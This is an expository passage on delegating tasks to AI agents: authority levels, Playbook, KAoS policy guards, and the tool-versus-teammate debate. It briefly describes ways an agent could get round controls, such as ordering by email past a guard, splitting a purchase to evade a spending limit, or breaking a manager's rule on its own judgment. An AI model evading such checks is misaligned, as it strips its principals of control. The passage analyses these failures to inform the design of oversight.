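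Levels of automation are also hard to compare across jobs. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether software that offers several ways to assign targets has the same level of automation as software that offers several routes. Without an answer, an instruction to run a whole mission at a "medium" level has no clear meaning. *Designing by Degree* adds that many of these scales fit poorly with the models people use to reason about who is responsible for each part of a decision.

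A scale can still be useful to someone who isn't designing the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's five levels to help sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter governance for the more autonomous ones. A manager with 300 agents has to decide which to inspect first, and knowing each agent's rough autonomy level helps.

An interdependence table is more informative for designers than a single level of autonomy. It would have shown the builders of the Electric Elves that Friday often lacked information rather than permission. With a better source of data on whether its user was on her way, Friday could have avoided interrupting her.

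## Delegating by plays, policies and permissions

A software assistant also has less need to interrupt people who have told it beforehand what they want and what it must not do. In delegation, a person sets a task or goal and its limits, the machine chooses how to carry it out, and the person keeps authority. This looks like a third relation, besides using a tool and working with a teammate. The person is in charge, as with a tool, but the machine has to work out much for itself, as a teammate would.

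### Five ways to instruct a subordinate

Christopher Miller points out in *Delegation Architectures* that people have controlled other independent actors for thousands of years by managing one another. He takes human supervisors as his model for controlling military drones. A supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match it. She can give detailed or loose instructions, depending on what the subordinate can handle, and the two need a shared language for talking about tasks.

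Miller describes five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine:

- **A goal** is a state of the world to bring about, such as the destruction of an airfield.
- **A plan** is a series of actions, such as flying an attack on the airfield.
- **A negative constraint** is something to avoid, such as flying through a certain valley.
- **A stipulation** is something the subordinate's plan must include, such as a particular meeting point.
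- **A policy** ranks outcomes by their value, so that the subordinate can choose between them.

A subordinate who cannot carry out one of the first four has to report it. A goal leaves more to the subordinate than a plan does. A drone with a plan has done its job once it has flown the mission, even if the runway is not destroyed. If it has a goal instead, it may use any available means, including some its supervisor would never have chosen, so she needs negative constraints more.

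### One play at three levels of detail

Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed an interface called Playbook, named after the book of plays that a sports team learns. A coach calls a play by name, and the players work out their own movements. In the software, a play is a named plan. The operator can fill in its details or leave them open, and a planning program fills in the rest using a model of the task that it shares with the operator.

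One prototype included a play called "Airfield Denial", which had the basic steps of flying in, attacking and flying out built in. The operator had to mark the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. She could then leave the rest of the planning to the program or specify details such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. She could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. If she chose a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the program would report that it could not find a plan.

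In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) analyzes a simpler play, "Overfly target", in which a drone passes close to a target and records images of it. The operator can call the play at three levels of detail.

| Level | What the operator commands | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whole play | "Overfly target" | Which drone to use, its route, and how to carry out every other step |
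| Main steps | "Achieve airborne", then "Fly to target", and so on | How to carry out each step, such as the route to the target |
| Single moves | A series of "Fly to waypoint" commands | How to fly from one point to the next |

The amount of detail is separate from the amount of authority. An operator could call the whole play and still insist on approving the plan before takeoff. Miller distinguishes seven levels of authority:

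- **Full:** the software acts and does not have to report.
- **Inform:** it acts and reports, but the supervisor cannot overrule it.
- **Override:** it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** it submits a plan and waits for consent.
- **Recommend:** it proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it.
- **Monitor:** it comments on the supervisor's own plan.
- **None:** the supervisor delegates nothing.

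The software can have different levels of authority for different steps of the same play. In Miller's example, it needs approval to launch a drone, has full authority over the flight to the target, and can only recommend how to photograph the target. If standing orders require a human to approve any weapon release, the software can have at most "approval" authority for that step. The supervisor can also limit resources, for instance by letting the software use one company's drone freely but requiring permission to use the battalion's.

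### Capture the flag with robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple form of Playbook. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could steer robots from point to point, call plays, or do both.

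In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. In the second, they did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Plays alone evidently did not cover everything that happened in the game.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes in detail. Some allowed only single moves, while others offered plays such as "patrol border", or "super-plays" that sent a group of robots to attack, defend or do a mixture of both. The interfaces also differed in whether a command went to one robot, all of them, or as many as the participant selected. Four interfaces allowed only one combination of command type and number of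 robots. The other four let participants choose how many robots to command, and the most flexible also let them choose the type of command.

The flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots but not with eight. Participants reported a higher workload when they could give only single moves, so plays themselves do not seem to have been the problem. Furukawa, who took part in the research, suspects that choosing among so many options took up the effort that flexibility was supposed to save.

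To examine this, he simulated an operator's mental work in 1,000 one-minute trials for each interface and team size. Workload was high with the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and most of the pattern resembled what participants had reported. But he had assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that eight robots need manual intervention more often than four. The simulation therefore shows that his explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out others. If he is right, a fighter pilot with several drones may be better off with a few well-chosen plays than with complete freedom to compose her own.

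### Permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers

A play mainly specifies what a machine should do, while a delegation policy is an explicit rule about what the machine may, must or must not do on a person's behalf, and when it must ask. Jeffrey Bradshaw, one of the engineers behind coactive design, and his colleagues built a system called KAoS for writing and enforcing such rules, with support from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA.

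KAoS uses four types of rule. A permission allows an action and a prohibition forbids it. An obligation requires an action when certain conditions arise, and a waiver lifts that requirement in particular circumstances. Together the rules determine how autonomous an agent is, with more permissions and fewer obligations giving it more freedom to act.

Rules can conflict in three ways. An agent may have both permission to do something and a prohibition against it, an obligation and a waiver for the same action, or an obligation to do something forbidden. KAoS settles these conflicts by precedence. Administrators rank the rules by their own judgment of what matters more, and where two rules overlap, the software can narrow the lower-ranking one until the conflict disappears.

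A program called a guard enforces the rules from outside the agent. It intercepts an action and checks it before letting it take effect, so the agent does not have to understand the rules or agree with them. This is a considerable advantage with language models, because a guard can stop a forbidden action even if the model misunderstands or fails to follow its written instructions. But a guard can stop only the actions that pass through it. If an agent also has an ordinary email account, it could order by email something the guard would have blocked.

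### A four-rule policy

Suppose a biology laboratory has a software agent that buys its supplies. The manager writes four rules, and the guard blocks any purchase that no rule permits.

| Priority | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prohibition | The agent must not order hazardous chemicals |
| 2 | Waiver | It need not ask for approval when ordering parts for a freezer that has failed |
| 3 | Obligation | It must get the manager's approval before placing any order over $200 |
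| 4 | Permission | It may place orders of up to $500 with approved suppliers |

On a Sunday night a freezer fails, and the agent tries to order a $320 compressor from an approved supplier. Rule 4 permits the order, and rule 1 does not apply. Rule 3 would require the manager's approval, but rule 2 covers freezer parts and outranks rule 3. The guard therefore lets the order through without contacting the manager.

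Now suppose the compressor comes in a kit with a can of flammable refrigerant, which the laboratory classes as hazardous. Rule 4 still permits the purchase, but rule 1 forbids it and has priority, so the guard blocks the order. The agent has to find a compressor sold separately or wake the manager.

The policy can also fail when the guard works correctly. If the only compressor available by Monday costs $620, no rule permits the purchase, even though the samples in the freezer may be worth far more. The policy can also allow spending that the manager meant to prevent. Rule 4 limits the size of each order rather than total spending, so the agent might find that it can buy the same machine as two $310 parts in separate orders.

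### Ranking outcomes in advance

Miller's fifth kind of instruction, a policy that ranks outcomes, is for situations that a supervisor cannot describe in advance. He and his colleagues designed such a system to share out the capacity of a battlefield communications network. Commanders gave each kind of request an importance between 0 and 1. In Miller's example, requests for weather information get 0.2, but a reconnaissance task's request for weather data to be sent from a particular satellite to a particular division gets 0.8. The software checks the rules in order, usually starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches the request.

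It then consults the policies of higher commanders. Suppose an officer rates a request at 0.9 and her superior rates it at 0.5. If the rule at that step is to use the superior's value, the request goes up the chain at 0.5. If the next commander rates it at 0.7 and the rule there is to average the two values, the request ends up at 0.6.

This method still depends on somebody anticipating the relevant kinds of message. Miller's illustration ends with a catch-all rule that gives a value of 0.1 to any request the other rules don't match, so an urgent warning of an unanticipated kind would wait behind the weather reports. Raising the catch-all value would move the warning up the queue, along with every unimportant message that nobody had anticipated.

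Parasuraman and others describe a similar weakness in *Adaptive automation*, an article about military command systems. Designers can program an aircraft's defenses to switch on when a particular event occurs, such as the start of a certain attack sequence, but this works only for events they anticipated.

A language model may do better in the laboratory, because it can recognize that saving the samples is worth an extra $120. But it would need authority to break the manager's rule, and the rule would then protect her less on nights when the model's judgment is poor. A more cautious designer would have the guard send the blocked order to a person.

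### Agents that delegate to other agents

The purchasing agent might itself delegate, for example by asking another company's agent to find the cheapest compressor. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for networks in which people and AI agents can give tasks to one another. They argue that existing methods of dividing up tasks rely on simple rules of thumb and cope poorly with changing conditions and unexpected failures.

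They treat delegation as a series of decisions. Besides choosing who will do a task, the parties have to settle what authority, responsibility and accountability go with it, where each role ends, what the delegator intends, and how to build trust in each other. A long chain of delegation makes all of this harder. If the laboratory's agent may spend $500, the agent it hires should not be able to spend $5,000 on the laboratory's behalf. Miller's network offers a precedent, because a commander's value can serve as a ceiling on the values below it.

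*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that do business with one another, implements parts of this framework in software. Its policy engine has eight deterministic checks, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result. It also has a queue for human review, commitments that two parties sign cryptographically, and identity certificates. Like the guard in KAoS, deterministic checks are appealing because an agent cannot change the result by arguing.

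Agents already in use have simpler versions of these controls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can write rules that allow an action, block it, or make the agent ask first. These correspond roughly to a permission, a prohibition and an obligation to seek approval. A programmer might let the agent run tests freely, make it ask before installing software, and block it from reading her password file.

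### Whose idea is delegation?

Advocates of supertools can argue that delegation fits their approach. Miller subtitled his paper "Playbooks and Policy for Keeping Operators in Charge", and the operator of a Playbook can take over as much of the detail as she likes. The person remains responsible, as Ben Shneiderman requires.

Teaming researchers have an equally good claim to Playbook. It works because the operator and the software share a model of the task, which is part of what psychologists mean by a shared mental model. The software must alert the operator when it cannot do its part, which is one of the duties in Klein and colleagues' compact. At the "monitor" level of authority, it criticizes a person's plan much as a copilot might.

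The RoboFlag experiments cannot support either claim over the other, because they varied the commands that people could give, not whether the robots volunteered information or whether the instructions called them tools or teammates. Delegation leaves those choices open, so two designers could both adopt Playbook and still disagree about whether a drone should suggest a play that its pilot hasn't called.

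Delegation also doesn't guarantee that a human is in charge. Miller notes that his terms "supervisor" and "subordinate" do not specify which one is the machine, and Tomašev and colleagues explicitly allow an AI to delegate to a person. A warehouse program could give a worker a goal, a deadline and a list of prohibitions, and let the worker choose the means. That would fit most of Miller's description of delegation but reverse the relation that Shneiderman wants. To keep authority with people, someone has to write that requirement into the policy.

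### When approval becomes a formality

Even then, a person can have formal authority but exercise little of it. *Adaptive automation* describes research on software that recommended decisions to people in a military command task. Bad recommendations harmed performance more when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. With more reliable software, people see fewer errors and are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation without questioning it.

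Those participants were receiving advice rather than requests for permission. But a manager who has approved 200 harmless orders in a row has a similar reason to stop reading them, and she would probably still get the blame for a bad one.

Plays can reduce how often an operator is asked for approval. If a drone's route has twelve waypoints, she can review the whole play once instead of approving each waypoint separately. But that one review is harder to do well, because she has to notice if the seventh leg crosses a valley she wanted to avoid. A prohibition on entering the valley works better here, since a guard can check every leg without consulting her.

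This suggests using rules for whatever people can specify in advance and keeping approval for the rest. The rules take work to set up. Miller warns that a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than he saves, and so can a policy that nobody maintains. With a well-maintained policy, the laboratory manager would get only one question that Sunday night, about the $620 compressor, and she would have a reason to read it.

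## Whether the dispute is only about words

Suppose two designers build the same control system for a drone, with the same plays, prohibitions and points at which the software must get approval. If one calls the drone a supertool and the other calls it a teammate, they seem to disagree only about a word. But designers who use different words don't always build the same thing, so the question is what would be left of the dispute if nobody could say "teammate".

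### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about the meaning of a word, and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes around the squirrel if "going around" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

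Chalmers tests such cases by forbidding the contested word and asking the parties to state some part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't itself about words, the original dispute had some substance. If they can't, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue about whether a man is a murderer can usually still argue about whether he stabbed the victim. But two people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may have nothing left to disagree about once they can't use the word "planet".

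The new disagreement also has to be part of the original one, which roughly means that settling the new question either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no others can express the same idea, as "good" would be in a language with only one moral term. "Teammate" isn't one of these, since researchers define it by roles, interdependence and goals.

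He offers the test as a rule of thumb, and philosophers still argue about what makes a dispute merely verbal. In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2013) finds problems with earlier accounts and proposes another. The test is useful even without an agreed definition, because it gives the parties something more specific to discuss.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who defends the word "teammate" may mean that some machines are teammates, that engineers should design machines as if they were, or that people should call them teammates. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

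The National Academies' committee, for example, recommended the second even though it judged that the AI of 2022 fell well short of an effective teammate. Johnson and Vera (2019) describe teaming as "an approach to what AI capabilities should be built, and how", which an engineer could follow without believing that any existing machine is a teammate. She could also build a machine with all the skills of a good copilot and sell it as a "flight assistant" so that customers don't expect too much. Conversely, a company can call an ordinary scheduling program a teammate without changing the program.

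The question of how to make AI is easily confused with the question of how people should view it. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the June 2026 issue of the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, has a title about the first and an abstract about the second. An engineer could answer the first question by adding a warning system, but that wouldn't answer the second.

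One common definition makes the claims harder to separate. Berretta and colleagues quote O'Neill's view that a human-autonomy team exists only if the people involved recognize the machine as a member. By this definition, a manager who persuades a crew to accept a drone as one of them has created a team, even though the drone flies exactly as it did before. Chalmers's test is easier to apply if one separates what a machine does from what people think of it.

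### Are machines teammates?

A teaming researcher who couldn't use the word "teammate" might say that a drone flying beside a crewed fighter has its own job in the formation, that its work and the pilot's depend on each other, and that both serve the same mission. An advocate of supertools might say that people set the drone's objectives, that the pilot must be able to predict and redirect it, and that people are responsible for what it does. All of these statements can be true together, and most people on either side could accept them all.

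One disagreement seems to remain, because Shneiderman reserves goals and intentions for people, while most definitions of a team require a common goal. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the test with the word "goal". Without that word, both camps can accept that the drone's software selects maneuvers that bring the drone closer to a position its operators have chosen, and that the software doesn't want to get it there.

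As a shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers also suggests giving each side's definition its own numbered term. Here, "teammate-1" could mean something with a distinct role in interdependent work toward a common objective, and "teammate-2" something that can also answer, morally and legally, for its part in the work. The drone may well be a teammate-1, but it is not a teammate-2. Shneiderman's argument from responsibility concerns teammate-2, while the National Academies' reply to him about rescue dogs concerns teammate-1.

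A discussion among human factors researchers in July 2023 gives this reading some support. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked members of a professional group on human-AI-robot teaming which word they preferred. Nancy Cooke accepted "teammate" under the standard definition of a team. She suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, and added that the word doesn't mean a machine is humanlike or in control. In ASU News' *AI as teammate* (2024), she said she didn't believe in replicating humans.

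Joseph Lyons agreed that machines can be teammates, provided they don't have to be the same kind of teammate as a person. He thought many of today's machines were tools that are sometimes "teammate-like". Christopher Miller, who developed Playbook, placed machines on a spectrum according to their complexity and independence. He blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but he is more likely to blame a robot when it disrupts the team's work. He allowed the word "teammate" mainly because users regularly treat complex machines much as they treat people, whatever researchers think of this.

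Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University didn't find the labels helpful. He thought people need an accurate mental model of what an agent can do for them and to them. He gave the example of his son, a musician, who sees a Gibson ES-335 built for playing blues where most people see a guitar. Similarly, knowing whether a drone is called a "tool" or a "teammate" doesn't help a pilot predict what it will do when the radio link fails.

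Michael Rayo of Ohio State University thought critics of "teammate" were mostly reminding everyone that machines aren't human. But he considered "tool" dangerous too, because it hides how a machine that draws conclusions from data affects its users' thinking. He preferred to ask how people and machines will jointly detect events, make sense of them and respond, which a designer can work on without using either word.

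Nobody in the discussion wanted machines to be in charge. This is good evidence that many teaming researchers reject the view their critics fear. It is weaker evidence that the two camps agree, because the participants were writing to a group devoted to teaming and heard Shneiderman's opinion only from people who had debated him.

According to Chalmers, two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a real dispute over the same sentence. Groom and Nass, for example, predicted that people would come to distrust robots and reject them from their teams, which could be false. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" and could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that it is a tool. Whether AI could take power from people is a question about the world, and it would remain even if the words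 "tool" and "agent" were forbidden.

### Human-led teams

Wei Xu, a researcher who writes for both communities, said in the 2023 discussion that a team has different roles, so an AI can be a teammate without being a leader. He was trying to persuade computer scientists that teaming is compatible with human-centered AI, but admitted he wasn't sure he would succeed.

In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) develop this proposal and treat AI as both an auxiliary tool and a teammate. They rank agents from level 0, which has no AI, to level 5, which can learn on its own, has a personality, and collaborates with others. Even a level 5 agent can change only its operational goals as needed, while people define the fundamental goals and make the critical and final decisions. Under this scheme, a rescue drone might change the order in which it searches buildings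 but couldn't call off the search.

The proposal answers Shneiderman's worry about losing control, and its position on final authority is hard to distinguish from his. The difficulty is deciding which decisions are critical. The order in which buildings are searched may seem like an operational detail, but it can become critical if someone in the last building is running out of air. Gao and colleagues also describe the highest form of collaboration as people and AI sharing authority and making joint decisions over long periods. A designer would still need a delegation policy specifying which decisions they share.

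Human leadership also doesn't settle how humanlike a machine should be. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* states that viewing AI as a prospective teammate doesn't imply humanlike agency, and *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) uses the word "teammates" without implying personhood. But the level 5 agent has emotions and a character, and Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University pointed out in the 2023 discussion that some social roboticists want machines to activate the same brain regions as human company does. Shneiderman would object to both that agent and that goal, even if a person made every important decision.

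### How should engineers design them?

Cohnitz (2020) argues in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Tong thinks that would be a mistake here, because the choice between tool and teammate is architectural and "not merely a semantic difference". In Tong's account, a person interacts with a colleague but works inside a tool, as a programmer works inside an editor. Designers who treat AI as a colleague build conversational agents, while those who treat it as a tool build graphical interfaces.

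The two sides would still disagree about how engineers should design machines if they stopped using the word "teammate." The table lists three of these disagreements and the positions each side tends to take.

| Question | Teaming researchers | Advocates of supertools | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a machine act or speak up unasked? | Yes, within limits | Seldom; it should display what it knows and let the person act | Compare a machine that takes initiative with a good display |
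| Should it challenge its user's judgment? | Yes, as a copilot would | It may enforce known safety limits and explain them | Plant errors in some plans and see which ones people correct |
| Is human teamwork a good source of designs? | Yes, with changes | No, it distracts designers from what computers do best | Give engineers different models to follow and test what they build |

A fair test of initiative should compare it with a strong alternative, such as a good instrument panel, because outperforming a machine that tells the pilot nothing would prove little. One group of pilots could fly with a drone that calls out threats and turns toward them, and another with a drone that waits for orders and displays everything its sensors detect. The experimenters would count missed threats and unwanted turns, and in some trials feed the drone a false sensor reading like those in the Boeing 737 MAX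 crashes. If the drone that takes initiative prevents many more misses than it causes harmful turns, the teaming researchers are right about this kind of mission, though perhaps not about software that can safely wait for its user.

Shneiderman could accept such a result and still call the drone a supertool. By Chalmers's criterion, then, the question of initiative belongs to the dispute over how to build the drone, not to Shneiderman's dispute with Cooke over whether it is a teammate. People can therefore agree that the dispute over whether it is a teammate is mostly verbal and still have good reason to argue about how to build it.

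Both camps already let machines refuse some commands, such as a pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust in the air. That refusal follows a fixed rule that the pilot can learn. But a program that tells a doctor her diagnosis is probably wrong is making a judgment, which may be worse than hers. To test whether a program should raise such objections, experimenters could give doctors a mixture of sound and faulty treatment plans. One version of the program would display the relevant evidence, another would object openly, and a third would require the doctor to answer its objection before continuing. The experimenters could then count how many faulty plans the doctors correct, how many sound ones they abandon, and how many doctors switch the objections off after a month.

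The argument over using human teamwork as a model is partly about where designers should look for ideas. Cooke wants them to draw on decades of research into how teams form, communicate and develop. Johnson and Vera argue that machines don't become easier to use as they become more intelligent, and note that pilots typically need longer training for advanced airliners than for older ones. They conclude that more capable machines also need to be better at working with people. An advocate of supertools could accept the point about airliners and ask for better controls.

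Some teaming researchers are closer to Shneiderman on this point than their vocabulary suggests. Gao and colleagues don't want to make imitating human teams the goal, because machines can do things that no human member can, such as examining a patient from inside the body. Cooke's comparison to another species also suggests a model other than the human copilot. One could therefore extend the experiment on whether the metaphor causes bad designs by having different engineers model the same rescue robot on a human crew member, a search dog, or an instrument. Operators who didn't know which model the engineers had followed would then use the robots to find hidden volunteers. If the robots modeled on a crew member found fewer volunteers than the others, that would support Shneiderman's complaint about designers' habits.

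### What should people call them?

Chalmers's test can't settle what to call a machine, because it bans the disputed word, and here the dispute is about the word itself. But he thinks some arguments about words matter, because the word carries strong associations, as "torture" does, or because a law or contract depends on it. Suppose an airline pays for an "AI teammate" and receives a program that answers questions but offers no information unprompted. If a flight then diverts for lack of fuel and the airline complains that a teammate would have mentioned the problem, who pays could depend on what "teammate" means.

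The effect on users of calling an AI a "teammate" can be tested, and experiments on trust and reliance have had mixed results. Alexandra Harris-Watson, who led some of them, warns in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* that the label could lead employees to resist the AI, or to feel that their organization is devaluing them and become less committed to it.

The word "tool" may also have drawbacks. In a conference poster, Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) report that people thought they were more accurate when the technology helping them had the role of "tool" than when it had the role of "teammate". Their confidence was justified if they really were more accurate, but otherwise the word "tool" had made them overconfident. An experiment could show which is true by comparing people's estimates of their own accuracy with their scores under each label.

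Tulk Jesso worried that humanlike agents could harm people other than their users. She suggested that treating machines as human and treating humans as less than human may lie on one psychological scale, so adding humanlike agents to an office might lead staff to be rude or unfair to one another. An employer could look for this effect by giving some departments a humanlike agent and others the same software with a plain interface, then tracking complaints between colleagues. To learn whether the name alone has this effect, the employer would have to change only the name and keep the interface the same.

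### Five kinds of team

Other writers have tried to get away from the two words altogether. Bruni and colleagues proposed a third, the sidekick. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, instead classify teams by how they work, using categories from the psychology of human teams. They sorted 54 studies from 53 papers by four characteristics:

- **Interdependence:** whether members contribute separately, take turns, go back and forth in pairs, or all work together at once.
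- **Roles:** whether each member could do the others' jobs.
- **Leadership:** whether one member leads, several lead together, members take turns, or someone outside the team is in charge.
- **Communication:** whether messages go through a central member, up and down a hierarchy, or freely among everyone.

These categories allow 96 combinations. Five occurred in at least three studies each, and Hughes and Habli named them AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity. Eight studies each had a combination found in no other study.

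*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* reports that nearly half the studies fell into the assistant type, in which one person and one AI take turns, and the person is in command and always starts the action. Shneiderman could call most of these systems tools without changing anything about them. The roles across the whole sample also fit that description, since the AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in two, while people managed in 20 and advised in four.

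This supports the view that much of the dispute is verbal, since many experiments on "teammates" tested machines that a critic of the word would accept. It also limits what those experiments can prove about more active machines. Hughes and Habli contrast two examples. In one, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building. In the other, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance drone. Researchers call both human-AI teams, but a finding about the door may not apply to the drone. Some papers are even vaguer. At one stage, Hughes and Habli dropped 111 of the 252 papers they were considering. Those 111 used "human-AI teaming" only for the performance of a system containing people and AI, and gave no further information about the setup.

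The classification has its own weaknesses. One researcher did all the coding, and some categories designed for people were hard to apply to software. Life span was especially hard to classify because many of the papers didn't specify how long the team was supposed to last. Hughes and Habli still regard life span as one difference between a team and a tool, since teams usually exist for more than one interaction. But a carpenter may keep the same hammer for thirty years, so a long life span can't be enough to make something a teammate.

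A reader who knows a system's four characteristics can tell who leads and who has to wait for whom, which is more than the word "tool" or "teammate" would tell them. None of the four directly records whether the machine may act without being asked or object to its user's plan. The sample also contained no negotiation, which the scheme defines as parties in conflict trying to reach an agreement. An AI that advises a person can still disagree with her, but these studies didn't examine what happens when the two have to settle a disagreement.
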